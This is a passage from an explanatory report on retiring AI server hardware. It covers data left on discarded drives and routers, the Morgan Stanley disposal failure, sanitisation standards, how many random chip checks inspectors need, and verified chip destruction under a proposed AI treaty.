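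Getting the server back doesn't undo any copying of its data, and an intact drive doesn't show that nobody has read it. The owner should cancel every password and key on the machine as soon as it goes missing. If the weights were encrypted and the key was stored elsewhere, the weights are probably safe. If the key was on the same machine, the owner should assume that the thief has both. The OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists model theft as a separate danger from damage to the equipment.

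The server's own records are little help in deciding what happened, because anyone who had full control of the machine could have deleted its logs, changed its clock or altered the program that reports on its condition. A clean report from a recovered server therefore does not rule out skilled tampering. Investigators should remove the drives and examine them on another computer. The owner should not reconnect the server to a network until someone has replaced or checked its firmware.

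A tracker with its own battery, radio and signing key doesn't depend on the server's software, so it may still be reliable after the server has been compromised. If it also has a light sensor and sends readings to the owner throughout the journey, it can record when someone opened the crate. A crate that stayed dark and kept moving for two days was probably never unpacked. If the tracker reports light six hours after the theft and the server comes back a week later, the owner knows that someone had most of a week to copy the drives. These inferences fail if the thief finds the tracker, leaves it in the dark and opens the crate somewhere else.

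## What discarded equipment has been found to retain

Companies also give up hardware willingly, to resellers, recyclers and repair shops. Researchers have been buying and examining old computers for more than 20 years, so there is good evidence of what ordinary equipment retains when it leaves a company, but much less evidence for AI servers.

### Used drives

In the early 2000s two MIT graduate students, Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, bought 158 used hard drives from eBay and other sellers for less than $1,000. Of the 129 that worked, the previous owners had properly sanitised only 12, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers* (2003). The other 117, or 91%, still held some data. One apparently came from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year's transactions.

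Most sellers had tried to erase data. They had formatted about 60% of the drives, but the Windows format command only read each block of the disk to check that it worked, without overwriting the data. Deleting a file also leaves its contents on the disk until the computer reuses the space. Shelat found more than 5,000 credit card numbers on one formatted drive.

The 91% figure includes any leftover data, however trivial. Lawrence Journal-World's *Discarded drives create privacy concerns* gives stricter counts from the same study. Sixty-nine of the working drives (53%) had recoverable files, and 49 (38%) had significant personal information, such as medical letters.

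Later surveys have found data on a similar share of drives. StorageNewsletter reported that University of Hertfordshire researchers found it on 59% of 200 used drives from the United States and Britain. Secure Data Recovery, a data-recovery firm, then bought 114 drives that sellers had listed as sanitised. Its *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives* (2023) says that engineers recovered files from 42, found 35 clean, and set aside 37 that were damaged or encrypted. The firm counts all 37 as failures in its headline claim that sellers had properly sanitised only 31% of the drives. Of the 77 drives it tested, 55% had recoverable files. The firm sells data destruction and so has a reason to prefer the more alarming figure, but even 55% gives no sign that sellers have improved much since 2003.

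In the newest survey, *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (2025), Schneider, Fukami and colleagues recovered data from 76 of 1,211 cheap USB sticks sold as new, or 6%. These sticks contained flash memory chips from older devices. None of 435 expensive sticks showed signs of recycled chips. The study's predecessor, *In Search of Lost Data* (2021), found data on 75 of 614 sticks, or 12%. If the later total includes those 614, the other 597 sticks added only one case, so the rate probably varies a lot with where and when people buy the sticks.

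Recycled memory chips matter to server owners because data can remain on a chip after the device it came from is gone. An owner who has tracked a drive to a recycler may not know where the chips inside it went.

Few buyers go looking for old data, however. A Swiss survey, *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, found that many buyers never inspect what is on a used device and that none of those surveyed used forensic techniques. The risk from one discarded drive is therefore much lower than 50%, but the risk grows with the number of drives sold. If a company sold 1,000 drives to different people, half of the drives held data and one buyer in 200 looked, there would be a 92% chance that at least one buyer found data.

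When a company fails, there may be nobody left to wipe its equipment. The Canadian computer retailer NCIX owed its landlord C$150,000 in rent when it went bankrupt. According to ITPro's *Unwiped servers and drives from NCIX appear on Craigslist*, a seller who claimed to be helping the landlord offered 300 desktop computers and 20 servers that the company had left in a warehouse. Many neoclouds are young companies with large debts, and a landlord or lender who seized their machines would have no particular reason to protect the data of the neoclouds' customers.

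### What stays in an AI server

Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of used AI servers, but manufacturers' documents show which parts keep their contents without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server that takes four of Nvidia's A100 chips, lists nearly 40 such parts, most of them tiny. It leaves out the GPUs and the main drives, so the table below adds figures from Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* and its product brief for the H100 card.

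| Part | Size | Keeps its contents without power? | What could be left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of eight H100 GPUs | 640 GB | No | Nothing |
| Main memory | Up to 8 TB | No | Nothing |
| Firmware chip on an H100 card | 1 MB | Yes | Firmware |
| Management controller's storage | 8 GB | Yes | Firmware, drivers and diagnostic tools |
| Backup flash on the drive controller | 8 GB | Yes | Data on its way to the drives when the power failed |
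| Flash in the front panel | 4 MB | Yes | The server's service tag and copies of its event log |
| Security chip | 128 bytes | Yes | Encryption keys |
| Solid-state drives | Terabytes | Yes | Model weights, customers' data and passwords |

A model's weights are in GPU memory only while the model is in use. In 2008 researchers at Princeton showed that ordinary computer memory can stay readable for seconds after a power cut, and for minutes or longer if chilled first. An intruder in a data centre might therefore copy some data from a machine that was running moments ago, but that data will be gone by the time a truck delivers the server to a buyer.

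The H100's firmware chip is far too small to hold a large model's weights. Even at one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would fill 70,000 such chips. But the chip could hold a secret key, which takes up only a few dozen bytes, or a tampered version of the firmware, which would mostly endanger the next owner.

That leaves the drives as the main place where weights survive. Nvidia's manual for the DGX B200, its eight-GPU server, has a procedure for wiping the solid-state drives that is more secure than deleting the files or reformatting. Many of these servers also have drives that encrypt whatever they store, and Nvidia's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* describes software for controlling the passwords. The software manages only the data drives, not the operating system drive, even if that drive can encrypt itself. Technicians who relied on this software alone would miss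 the logs and saved passwords that a server usually keeps on its operating system drive.

They could also miss the network equipment. Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which connect AI servers, contain their own solid-state drives, and Nvidia provides a separate command to wipe them.

Faulty parts are easy to overlook because a drive that won't start can't be wiped in the ordinary way. For its older DGX A100 server, Nvidia sold a service that let customers keep defective drives instead of returning them, and a broader one covering every component that might hold data. According to the datasheet, which Altair distributes, the reason was that sensitive data might remain on the parts. Both services required a support contract, so a second-hand owner without one would have had to send the parts back or do without the replacement.

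GPU memory can still hold one customer's data when a rented machine passes to the next, because the machine often stays powered on. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reported a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm that let one program read what another had left in a small, fast part of the GPU's memory. On one AMD card, the flaw leaked about 181 megabytes for each question put to a small language model, enough to reconstruct the answer. Switching the machine off would have cleared that memory, so the flaw matters little for retired hardware.

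### Passwords and keys that still work

The best evidence on surviving credentials comes from used network routers. The security company ESET was buying some for a test laboratory when its researchers noticed that the first to arrive still had the settings of a well-known Silicon Valley software firm. They bought 18 in all, of types that usually sell for $50 to $150, and examined them using only standard commands and the manufacturers' own tools, without opening a case. *How I (could’ve) stolen your corporate secrets for $100* (Camp, 2023) describes the results.

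One router was dead and two were a matched pair from a single network, which left 16 networks. The researchers could read the complete configuration for nine of them, or 56%. The previous owners had wiped five routers properly, and the other two were better protected and revealed only network addresses. With such a small sample, the true share of readable routers could be from about a third to three-quarters. Camp suspects a new power supply might have revived the dead router with its settings intact.

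All nine configurations identified the former owner. Eight contained keys that routers use to recognise each other, and eight had administrators' passwords in a scrambled form that an attacker might be able to crack. Seven had credentials for a virtual private network, which lets people into a company's internal systems from outside. Some of the routers had belonged to IT firms that run networks for other organisations. Two of those firms had hundreds of clients, most of whom would never have known that the router existed.

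The management controller in an AI server presents much the same risk. It is a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators start the server, update its firmware and view its screen remotely, even when the main processors are off. Wiping the server's drives doesn't remove the controller's own accounts, passwords and network settings. In 2013 the US government's computer emergency team warned that controllers using a common standard called IPMI store passwords in a form that others can recover. It advised owners to clear the passwords before disposal or, if the manufacturer gave no way of doing so, to destroy the flash chip or the whole main board. Administrators often use one password for many servers, so a single discarded controller could give access to servers still in use.

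Certificates can also remain valid after a sale. A certificate is a signed file used to verify a machine's identity on a network. It stays valid until it expires or an administrator revokes it, even if the machine has been removed from the inventory. In a large company, different people often handle the inventory and the certificates. Suppose a company retires 2,000 machines a year, forgets to revoke 5% of their certificates, and issues certificates that last a year. At any time, about 50 machines that now belong to other people would still have a working certificate. These figures are invented, but the company could find its own by comparing its list of retired machines with its list of valid certificates.

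A device key stays with the chip for life, and the chip will sign a challenge for anyone who owns it. If a company's network admits every chip with a valid signature, it will admit chips the company has sold, so the network also has to check each chip against a current list of the company's own hardware.

The next owner, by contrast, needs to make the machine trust only them. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (2026) tested this on the PinePhone, a phone with an unusually open design. The researchers could achieve hardware-based security only by rebuilding the phone's basis of trust at a low level, which was complicated and easy to get wrong. This would probably be harder on an AI server, which has more firmware than a phone, much of it secret.

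### Transmitters that nobody switched off

Discarded emergency beacons can still send distress signals. Boats and aircraft carry these beacons to summon help. Once activated, a beacon sends a coded burst to satellites about every 50 seconds, using a battery designed to sit unused for years. Rescuers look up the code in a register and telephone the owner. When people throw old beacons away with the battery still inside, a bulldozer or crusher can set one off, and a search crew follows the signal to a rubbish tip. If the owner sold the boat without updating the register, the rescuers also telephone the wrong person.

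A retired transmitter can be useful to others as well as a nuisance. Anik F1R, a Canadian communications satellite launched in 2005, had lost nearly all its customers to a newer satellite by 2021 but had not yet moved to the distant orbit where operators park dead ones. Karl Koscher, a security researcher, and some friends got permission to use a disused ground station and one of the satellite's channels. They used a radio that cost about $300 to broadcast talks from a hacker conference and some old films to much of North America. The satellite repeats any strong enough signal on the right frequency without checking who sent it. Koscher's group had a licence, but someone without one could have done the same with a big enough dish.

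The transmitter most likely to be left on a resold server is a shipping tracker. It would report its location to the company that runs the tracking service, and whoever holds the account there could see the address of the buyer's data centre without the buyer knowing. The account holder might be the first owner, but could equally be a freight company or an insurer that has forgotten about the shipment. By the earlier battery estimate, a tracker that reported every hour could keep working for about three years if somebody kept paying for its mobile connection.

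A monitoring program left on a sold server would reveal more about the buyer's business. Wiping the system drive removes Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent. If the seller didn't wipe the drive or unenrol the machine, the agent would presumably keep reporting to Nvidia's service, and the seller's dashboard would show the server's workload and new city.

Even after the drives are wiped, a server's management controller can send alerts about events such as failed fans and opened cases to the addresses the first owner entered. Alerts to an internal address will not be delivered from the buyer's network, but those to an ordinary email address may well arrive. If the first owner has gone out of business and its internet domain has lapsed, anyone who registers the domain could receive them. These are inferences from how such systems work, and nobody seems to have counted how many resold servers still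 report to a former owner.

### Chips that go on working

A server with no data, passwords or trackers still has its computing power, and there is a growing trade in extending its life. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which owners there can't send back to Nvidia. One firm handled up to 500 chips a month and tested its repairs in a room that could hold 256 servers. The United States had banned sales of the H100 to China before Nvidia could ship it there in any quantity, so the repair trade is indirect evidence of smuggling.

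Repairers can also move a processor to a different board. In late 2023 Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese factories were removing the processors and memory from RTX 4090 gaming cards and soldering them to slimmer boards that fit in servers. Repair shops elsewhere have since found processors missing from faulty second-hand RTX 4090s. A recycler's photograph of a pile of cards is therefore weak evidence that the cards still have their processors.

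Data-centre chips are even easier to separate from the server. On Nvidia's HGX H100, eight GPUs share one board that weighs 24 kilograms. Someone could lift the board out and install it in another server, leaving behind the case, the drives, the management controller and nearly every label that an auditor would check. The board can perform up to 16 quadrillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so removing it would take away practically all the original server's value for AI.

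Nvidia describes a repair for its H100 generation that permanently shuts off a faulty section of memory by setting tiny fuses in the chip, after which the GPU runs normally. The repair changes the measurements that attestation checks, so a repaired chip may fail attestation on a machine with an older driver. If a used H100 fails attestation, an inspector should update the driver before suspecting tampering.

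Evidence on how long AI chips last is limited because most of them are only a few years old. The replacement rate at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, 0.45% a year, would leave 98% of chips working after five years. Meta's figures from training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s are much worse. In 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times, equivalent to about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. If every interruption meant a dead chip, only 62% would survive for five years.

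Many interruptions end with a restart or a repair, so the true figure is probably closer to the higher one. Even at the lower figure, a company that wrote off 10,000 chips after five years would discard about 6,200 working ones. CoreWeave's contracts to rent out its A100s for up to nine years suggest customers would want these chips. A server that an owner scraps because one GPU has failed also contains seven others, and a dealer can build one working server from two of these.

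### How Morgan Stanley lost its drives

The most complete account of a disposal that went wrong comes from American financial regulators. Most of the detail is in the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) against Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In 2014 Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to clear two data centres, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The movers had no experience of destroying data. Their bid named an electronic-waste specialist as a partner that would wipe and sell the equipment, with 60% to 70% of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley. But Morgan Stanley never vetted the specialist, and it approved the movers on the understanding that they would use no subcontractor.

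The job, which ended in 2016, involved about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but 53 were storage arrays containing about 1,000 hard drives in total, and some of the customer information was unencrypted. The movers also took away about 8,000 backup tapes.

For a short time the specialist received the equipment and recorded every item in a database that Morgan Stanley could consult, but nobody there did. Then the movers dropped the specialist and began selling the hardware to another company, which believed the drives were already clean. That company gave the movers certificates stating that it had taken possession of the goods and accepted the risk of loss. The movers passed these on as "certificates of destruction", and Morgan Stanley didn't read them. Morgan Stanley also kept paying for wiping that no longer took place. In May 2017, two months after learning of problems with the movers'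 records, it lowered their risk rating from moderate to low.

Morgan Stanley found out that October, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the data. It bought those drives back, and in June 2021 it obtained another 14 from a different buyer, 13 of which contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order. The only evidence that anyone burned the 8,000 tapes is an email mentioning a mismatched lot number, which the unvetted company sent about 18 months after the supposed burning.

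Morgan Stanley's own rules might have limited the damage. A storage array splits each file across several drives, so a stranger needs most of them, in the right order, to read it. The rules therefore advised staff against moving several drives from one array together without secure transport. The movers took the drives away still in their cabinets, and the unvetted company resold them that way.

Another job shows that records can be unreliable even when the equipment really was destroyed. In 2017 the movers gave Morgan Stanley a certificate for 61 servers that didn't list the 244 drives inside. Morgan Stanley asked for a full list, but the serial numbers on it didn't match its own. Each drive had more than one serial number, and the two firms had recorded different ones. The drives had already been destroyed, so Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers which numbers belonged to the same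 drive. An AI server could cause the same confusion, because its case, boards and GPUs each have their own serial numbers.

Morgan Stanley also lost track of 42 devices from its branch offices. It could have encrypted them from the start but didn't turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a software flaw left older data readable. According to court papers in a customers' lawsuit, reported by Reuters and summarised by S&P Global, the firm later recovered the servers that went missing in 2019. The SEC's order doesn't mention this recovery.

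The SEC imposed a $35 million penalty on Morgan Stanley. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already imposed a $60 million penalty in its *Consent Order* (2020) for poor oversight of the two data centres and similar failures in 2019. Morgan Stanley also paid $60 million to settle the customers' lawsuit and $6.5 million to six states. The total of $161.5 million comes to about $11 for each of the roughly 15 million customers affected, or about $160,000 for each of the 1,000 drives in the storage arrays. The states' investigators conclude in the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Attorney General Clark and Commissioner Gaffney Announce $595,000 Settlement with Morgan Stanley* (2023) that adequate control of vendors and a proper hardware inventory could have prevented both losses.

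## How to retire AI hardware and prove where it went

Morgan Stanley had contracts, certificates and a database for its old drives, but nobody checked them against the hardware. A good retirement procedure requires that check every time a server changes hands. It also has to account for the server's computing power, which the standard guidance on wiping drives doesn't cover.

### One server, step by step

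The table lists the steps for taking one eight-GPU server from the rack to its next owner or the crusher. Only the third step has a well-known standard. The others mostly guard against the ways owners have lost track of older equipment.

| Step | What to do | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconcile | While the server still runs, have each GPU sign a challenge; compare all serial numbers with the purchase records and fleet software | Parts list with every serial number on each part, signed by two people |
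| 2. Copy | Save the files and logs that the owner must keep | List of copied files, and a test that they open |
| 3. Sanitise | Purge the data drives, the operating system drive and any other storage; pull out drives that fail | One certificate per drive |
| 4. Reset | Install the manufacturer's current firmware; delete the management controller's accounts, alert addresses and network settings | Firmware versions and a new attestation result |
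| 5. Revoke | Cancel the server's certificates and passwords; take its GPUs off the network's list of approved chips | Time of each cancellation |
| 6. Unenrol | Remove the server from the fleet software | Signed inventory report from before the removal, and the removal date |
| 7. Track | Remove old trackers; assign one to this journey | Tracker number and the names of everyone who can see its position |
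| 8. Seal | Seal the crate | Seal number and photographs, sent separately |
| 9. Transport | Agree a latest arrival time and who raises the alarm | Carrier's signed receipt |
| 10. Receive | Check the seal and the parts; have the GPUs sign again | Receipt naming every part and any discrepancy |
| 11. Resell or destroy | Check the buyer against the export rules, or destroy the parts in front of a witness | Sale contract or destruction certificate, matched to the parts list |

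The GPUs' signatures are the most useful of these records. If the GPUs sign with the same eight keys in the rack and on the receiver's test bench, the same eight GPUs made the journey, even if their labels were lost or changed. The receiver should test the machine before signing for it, because a receipt for "one server" doesn't show whether any GPUs are missing.

A technician has to save the signed inventory report and run the unenrol command before wiping the operating system drive in step 3, because the fleet software's agent runs on that operating system. The rest of step 6 can wait. Technicians may need the server's certificates to log in during steps 3 and 4, but someone must revoke them before the truck leaves. If the server disappears before then, the owner should revoke everything immediately.

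### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual American reference for wiping drives is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced a version from 2014. The July 2025 public draft, which NIST finalised that September, defines three levels of sanitisation.

| Level | Typical method | Whom it should defeat | Can someone reuse the drive? |
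|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting all the space a user can reach, or a factory reset | Someone with ordinary software and a normal connection to the drive | Yes |
| Purge | The drive's built-in sanitise command, or erasing its encryption keys | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Usually |
| Destroy | Melting, burning or disintegrating the drive | A state-of-the-art laboratory | No |

Clearing a solid-state drive is weak evidence that its data is gone, because these drives have spare space that the user can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, where the user can address only 900. If a server had 30 terabytes of such drives, an overwrite couldn't reach about 3.6 terabytes, which is more than enough to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. Repeating the overwrite doesn't help much. Some older procedures called for as many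 as 39 passes, and the draft advises against them.

Purging also reaches the spare space. The fastest way to purge an encrypted drive is cryptographic erasure, which deletes the key in a fraction of a second and leaves only scrambled data. It works only if the drive was encrypting before anyone stored sensitive data on it and if every copy of the key is gone, including backups. Morgan Stanley could not have relied on this method for the branch-office devices where the bank turned on encryption years late. Reading the drive afterwards can't prove that the erasure worked, because a copy of the key could survive somewhere else.

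How well destruction protects data depends on the method. A laboratory may still be able to read parts of a drive that someone has bent, cut or shot through. As drives store data more densely, even small fragments hold a lot of it, so Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising for all but the least sensitive data. A recycler's video of a shredder is therefore poor evidence that model weights are gone. An owner with weights to protect would do better to purge the drives first and then destroy them. The drives are probably a small part of the price of a $550,000 server, so the owner can still sell the rest.

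The draft separates two checks that certificates often treat as one. Verification asks whether the wiping tool finished without errors, and validation asks whether the result is good enough for the data that was on the drive. A technician could run a clear command perfectly on a drive full of weights, and the job would pass verification but fail validation. Nobody has to read back a sample of the drive unless the organisation's own rules require it, so confidence in the wipe depends heavily on whether the manufacturer built the command properly.

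A full certificate lists the drive's maker, model and serial number, the sanitization level and technique, the tool and its version, the drive's destination if known, and the name and signature of the person who checked the work. A certificate that only cites 800-88 is much less useful, because the final revision of that standard leaves the details of most techniques to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883 (NIST, 2025). The buyer therefore needs to know which technique the seller used.

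Even a full set of certificates covers only the drives that reached the person wiping them. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording each drive when it enters the organisation, when it leaves its last place of use and when it arrives for sanitisation. A company with 990 certificates knows to look for ten more drives only if its records show that it bought 1,000.

### When to take the tracker off

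The receiver should remove the tracker after checking the seal and the parts but before moving the server to its final site. If the seller removes it at the loading dock, nobody can follow the server in transit, when thieves are most likely to take it. A tracker left on after delivery lets the seller see where the buyer keeps its machines. Both sides should sign for the removal, and the seller should close the tracking account the same day.

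Deliveries can go wrong, so the account also needs an expiry date, perhaps a week after the latest arrival time. The sale contract should list every tracker. The seller may reasonably hide a second tracker from the driver, but should tell the buyer where it is once the crate has arrived. If the buyer wants to keep a tracker, the seller can transfer the account and give up its own access.

The tracker should stay attached to a server bound for destruction until the server is next to the shredder. It has to come off then because a lithium battery can catch fire when shredded. The tracker's last position proves only that the tracker reached the recycler's address, and it would be the same if the recycler secretly sold the server instead of destroying it.

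The device key inside each GPU can't be removed, so the seller should report the new owner to whoever keeps the ownership register, if there is one.

### Inspectors, cameras and short-notice returns

These records come from the owner and its contractors, so an export official or treaty inspector will sometimes want to see the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send its licence, rack plan and serial numbers before an on-site inspection, along with the names and credentials of the staff who will attend. The names matter because in the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. During the visit, the inspector would pick serial numbers at random, find those chips, check that they work and photograph them.

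The US export bureau would start with a poor list of the hardware each company has. Its licence and shipping records show what a company has received over the years, but not what it has now. The bureau requires regular inventory reports from only some of its licence holders and approved buyers, namely certain pre-approved data centres, which report twice a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous.

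Video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that software can generate convincing live footage of a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest fixed cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key, each in view of another camera, so that anyone tampering with one is filmed by another. Nuclear inspectors have a system that adds laser scanners, so a faker would have to deceive the cameras and scanners at the same time. Where nobody can install cameras, an employee can carry one through the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

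Under the random return requests mentioned earlier, the bureau would pick serial numbers from a central register, and the owner of each chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US diplomatic or trade office. The owner would have to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to ship the chip from an unauthorised place. The bureau could lend a replacement from a reserve stock in the meantime. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit. The offices would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

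A company that had moved chips to its own site in China might still be able to return one before the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. It would have much more trouble retrieving a chip it had sold to a stranger. Return requests are therefore probably better at exposing resale than at exposing a company that keeps its own chips in the wrong country.

### How many chips to check

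Random checks can expose missing chips in the same way as secretly opened servers, so an inspector doesn't need to see every chip. If a share *m* of the chips on the owner's list is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 5% of the items are missing, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses the same formula, multiplied by the number of times a year the inspector has to repeat the checks.

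| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so 59 checks do as well for 100,000 chips as for 1,000. (In a very small fleet, each check uses up a noticeable part of the list. With 100 chips, 45 checks are enough.)

Many chips could be missing even if all 59 that the inspector checks are present. If the owner has 100,000 chips, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are missing, but 5% is 5,000 chips, or 625 servers, which would cost about $344 million at the American price. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing server among 12,500, the inspector would have to check 95% of them. Repeating the checks helps if the same chips stay missing. If 0.5% of the chips were gone, 59 new checks every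 month would give the inspector a 97% chance of finding a missing one within a year.

Chips also tend to go missing a whole server at a time. If 5% of servers are missing, an inspector who checks all 64 GPUs in eight servers has only a 34% chance of discovering it. The 59 chips should therefore come from 59 different servers.

The inspector must also draw the sample from the list of what the owner bought, because a sample taken from the racks can't include a missing chip. For machines that have left the fleet, the inspector should call some of the people who signed the receipts and destruction certificates.

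The formula assumes that every check is correct. If inspectors would mistake a good replica for the real chip half the time, they would need 119 checks instead of 59. Return requests can also miss diverted chips. If an owner has diverted 5% of its chips and can get half of them back before the deadline, 59 requests would cover about three diverted chips on average, and the chance of exposing the owner would fall from 95% to 78%.

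### Chips reported as failed

The easiest excuse for a missing chip is that it broke. The supercomputing centre replaced 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or 2,250 over five years, enough to fill 281 servers. An operator with a million would have to account for 4,500 a year.

The true rate could easily be half or double that rough estimate. An operator with 100,000 chips could report 900 failures in a year instead of 450 without looking unusual. If the extra 450 were false, it could divert about $31 million worth of hardware a year at the American price. It could also cite Meta's much higher rate of interruptions to defend its count.

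False failure reports are more dangerous than ordinary gaps in the inventory because they remove chips from it. If the 450 diverted chips were still listed, 665 random checks would have a 95% chance of revealing that at least one was missing, but once the operator has written them off, no number of checks on the remaining fleet will reveal the loss.

The remedy is to make operators keep their failed chips and to sample those separately. If half of the 900 reports are false, asking to see the failed chips from five random reports has a 97% chance of turning up at least one false report. A year's failed chips would fit in a small locked room. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, also calls for an investigation whenever one owner reports that a large number of chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

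However, a dead chip can't sign a challenge, so checking one takes more work. The inspector can first try it in another server, because many faults aren't permanent. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied the same supercomputing centre and counted more than 63,000 errors on 848 GPUs in 855 days. Technicians could clear most kinds with a reset or a restart. When a server lost its internal connection to a GPU, the cause was often a loose contact. An error log is therefore weak evidence that a chip is beyond repair.

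The log can still support an honest owner's claim that a chip failed. One GPU produced 99% of the most common type of memory error, and a report that a chip with that history had failed would be believable. But faults in the small processor that manages the GPU nearly always came without warning, so a clean log doesn't prove that an owner is lying. Serious memory faults also appeared mostly while the centre was testing new equipment, so an operator that has just installed thousands of chips may honestly report more failures than usual.

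If the chip stays dead, the inspector can compare its printed numbers, and any number burned into the chip, with the parts list. The inspector should also take off the heat sink to check that the processor is still on the board, and compare scratches and solder marks with photographs from the day of installation. This is weaker evidence than a signature, because a diverter could buy a broken GPU, copy a missing chip's numbers onto it and present it as the failed one. Detailed photographs from before the failure would make this harder, and they cost almost nothing.

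### Destruction under an international agreement

A company that retires its own server mostly needs to satisfy itself, its customers and perhaps the export bureau that the chips are gone. Under a treaty that limited AI computing, it would also have to satisfy rival governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft of such a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. A single eight-GPU B300 server would probably exceed that limit.

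Each country would update its register of these chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. An international technical body would have to approve the move. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until that body had certified their destruction, so a country could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Nobody could destroy a chip without oversight, or salvage or resell its parts without permission.

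The draft leaves the method of destruction to an unwritten annex. The NIST levels are of limited use here because they concern data. A GPU without power holds no model weights, so the inspectors aim to ensure that it never computes again. The crusher has to break the processor itself, because repair shops already move intact processors to new boards. The pieces can be much larger than those of a destroyed drive, because a cracked processor is useless and holds no secret data.

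The riskiest time is between identifying a chip and destroying it. Each working chip should sign a challenge immediately before destruction and stay in full view of the inspectors until it is in pieces. If an hour passes in between, or someone carries the chip into another room, an operator could swap it for a dead one with the same label. Baker considers the possibility that an operator falsely reports melting chips and sells them instead, and suggests having inspectors watch the procedure, with unattended cameras as a backup.

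He also mentions storing chips until they are obsolete, which would make destroying them less urgent. That looks less practical now than it did in 2023, since customers have agreed to rent A100s until they are nine years old. The chips might have to be stored under guard for a decade.

Chips can also disappear on the way to the crusher. Baker proposes cameras throughout the journey, satellite trackers on the vehicles, and random checks at both ends. He would require each site to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, so that an operator couldn't tell inspectors that the chip they wanted had just left. Bringing a crusher to the data centre would be simpler because it avoids the journey.

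Nuclear disarmament gives some reason for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under a 1987 treaty, and Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems. In 2001, however, Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of one missile type's stages. Parties to a chip treaty could have the same argument over cracked processors unless the treaty defined destruction precisely from the start. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed the ships to be scrapped by name. A chip treaty could similarly list device keys.

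The worst failures involved things that nobody had declared. In its early decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later investigated undeclared facilities in four countries, and in three of them it learned of the facilities mainly from intelligence agencies. A country could likewise destroy every chip on its register under perfect supervision and keep 50,000 others that it never registered.

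Chips are much easier to hide than missiles. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips are hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance. They would therefore start counting chips at the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. For the millions of chips already sold, they think governments could set up an ownership register within a year and then check a random sample in person. Chips resold before the register existed would be the hardest to find.

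### Cost, secrecy and waste

The number of inspectors needed seems manageable. Shavit estimated that in a world with 10 million chips, about 232,000 chip checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching any forbidden training run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within a month. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With five times as many chips, the same formula gives about 1,160 inspectors.

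Inspectors would have to witness every destruction, so sampling wouldn't reduce that part of the work. Suppose that 2 million chips, or 250,000 servers, retire each year, and that a team of two can watch the destruction of 40 servers a day for 200 days a year. The world would need about 31 teams, and governments could afford even ten times that many. For a small company, the main burden would be waiting for the inspectors.

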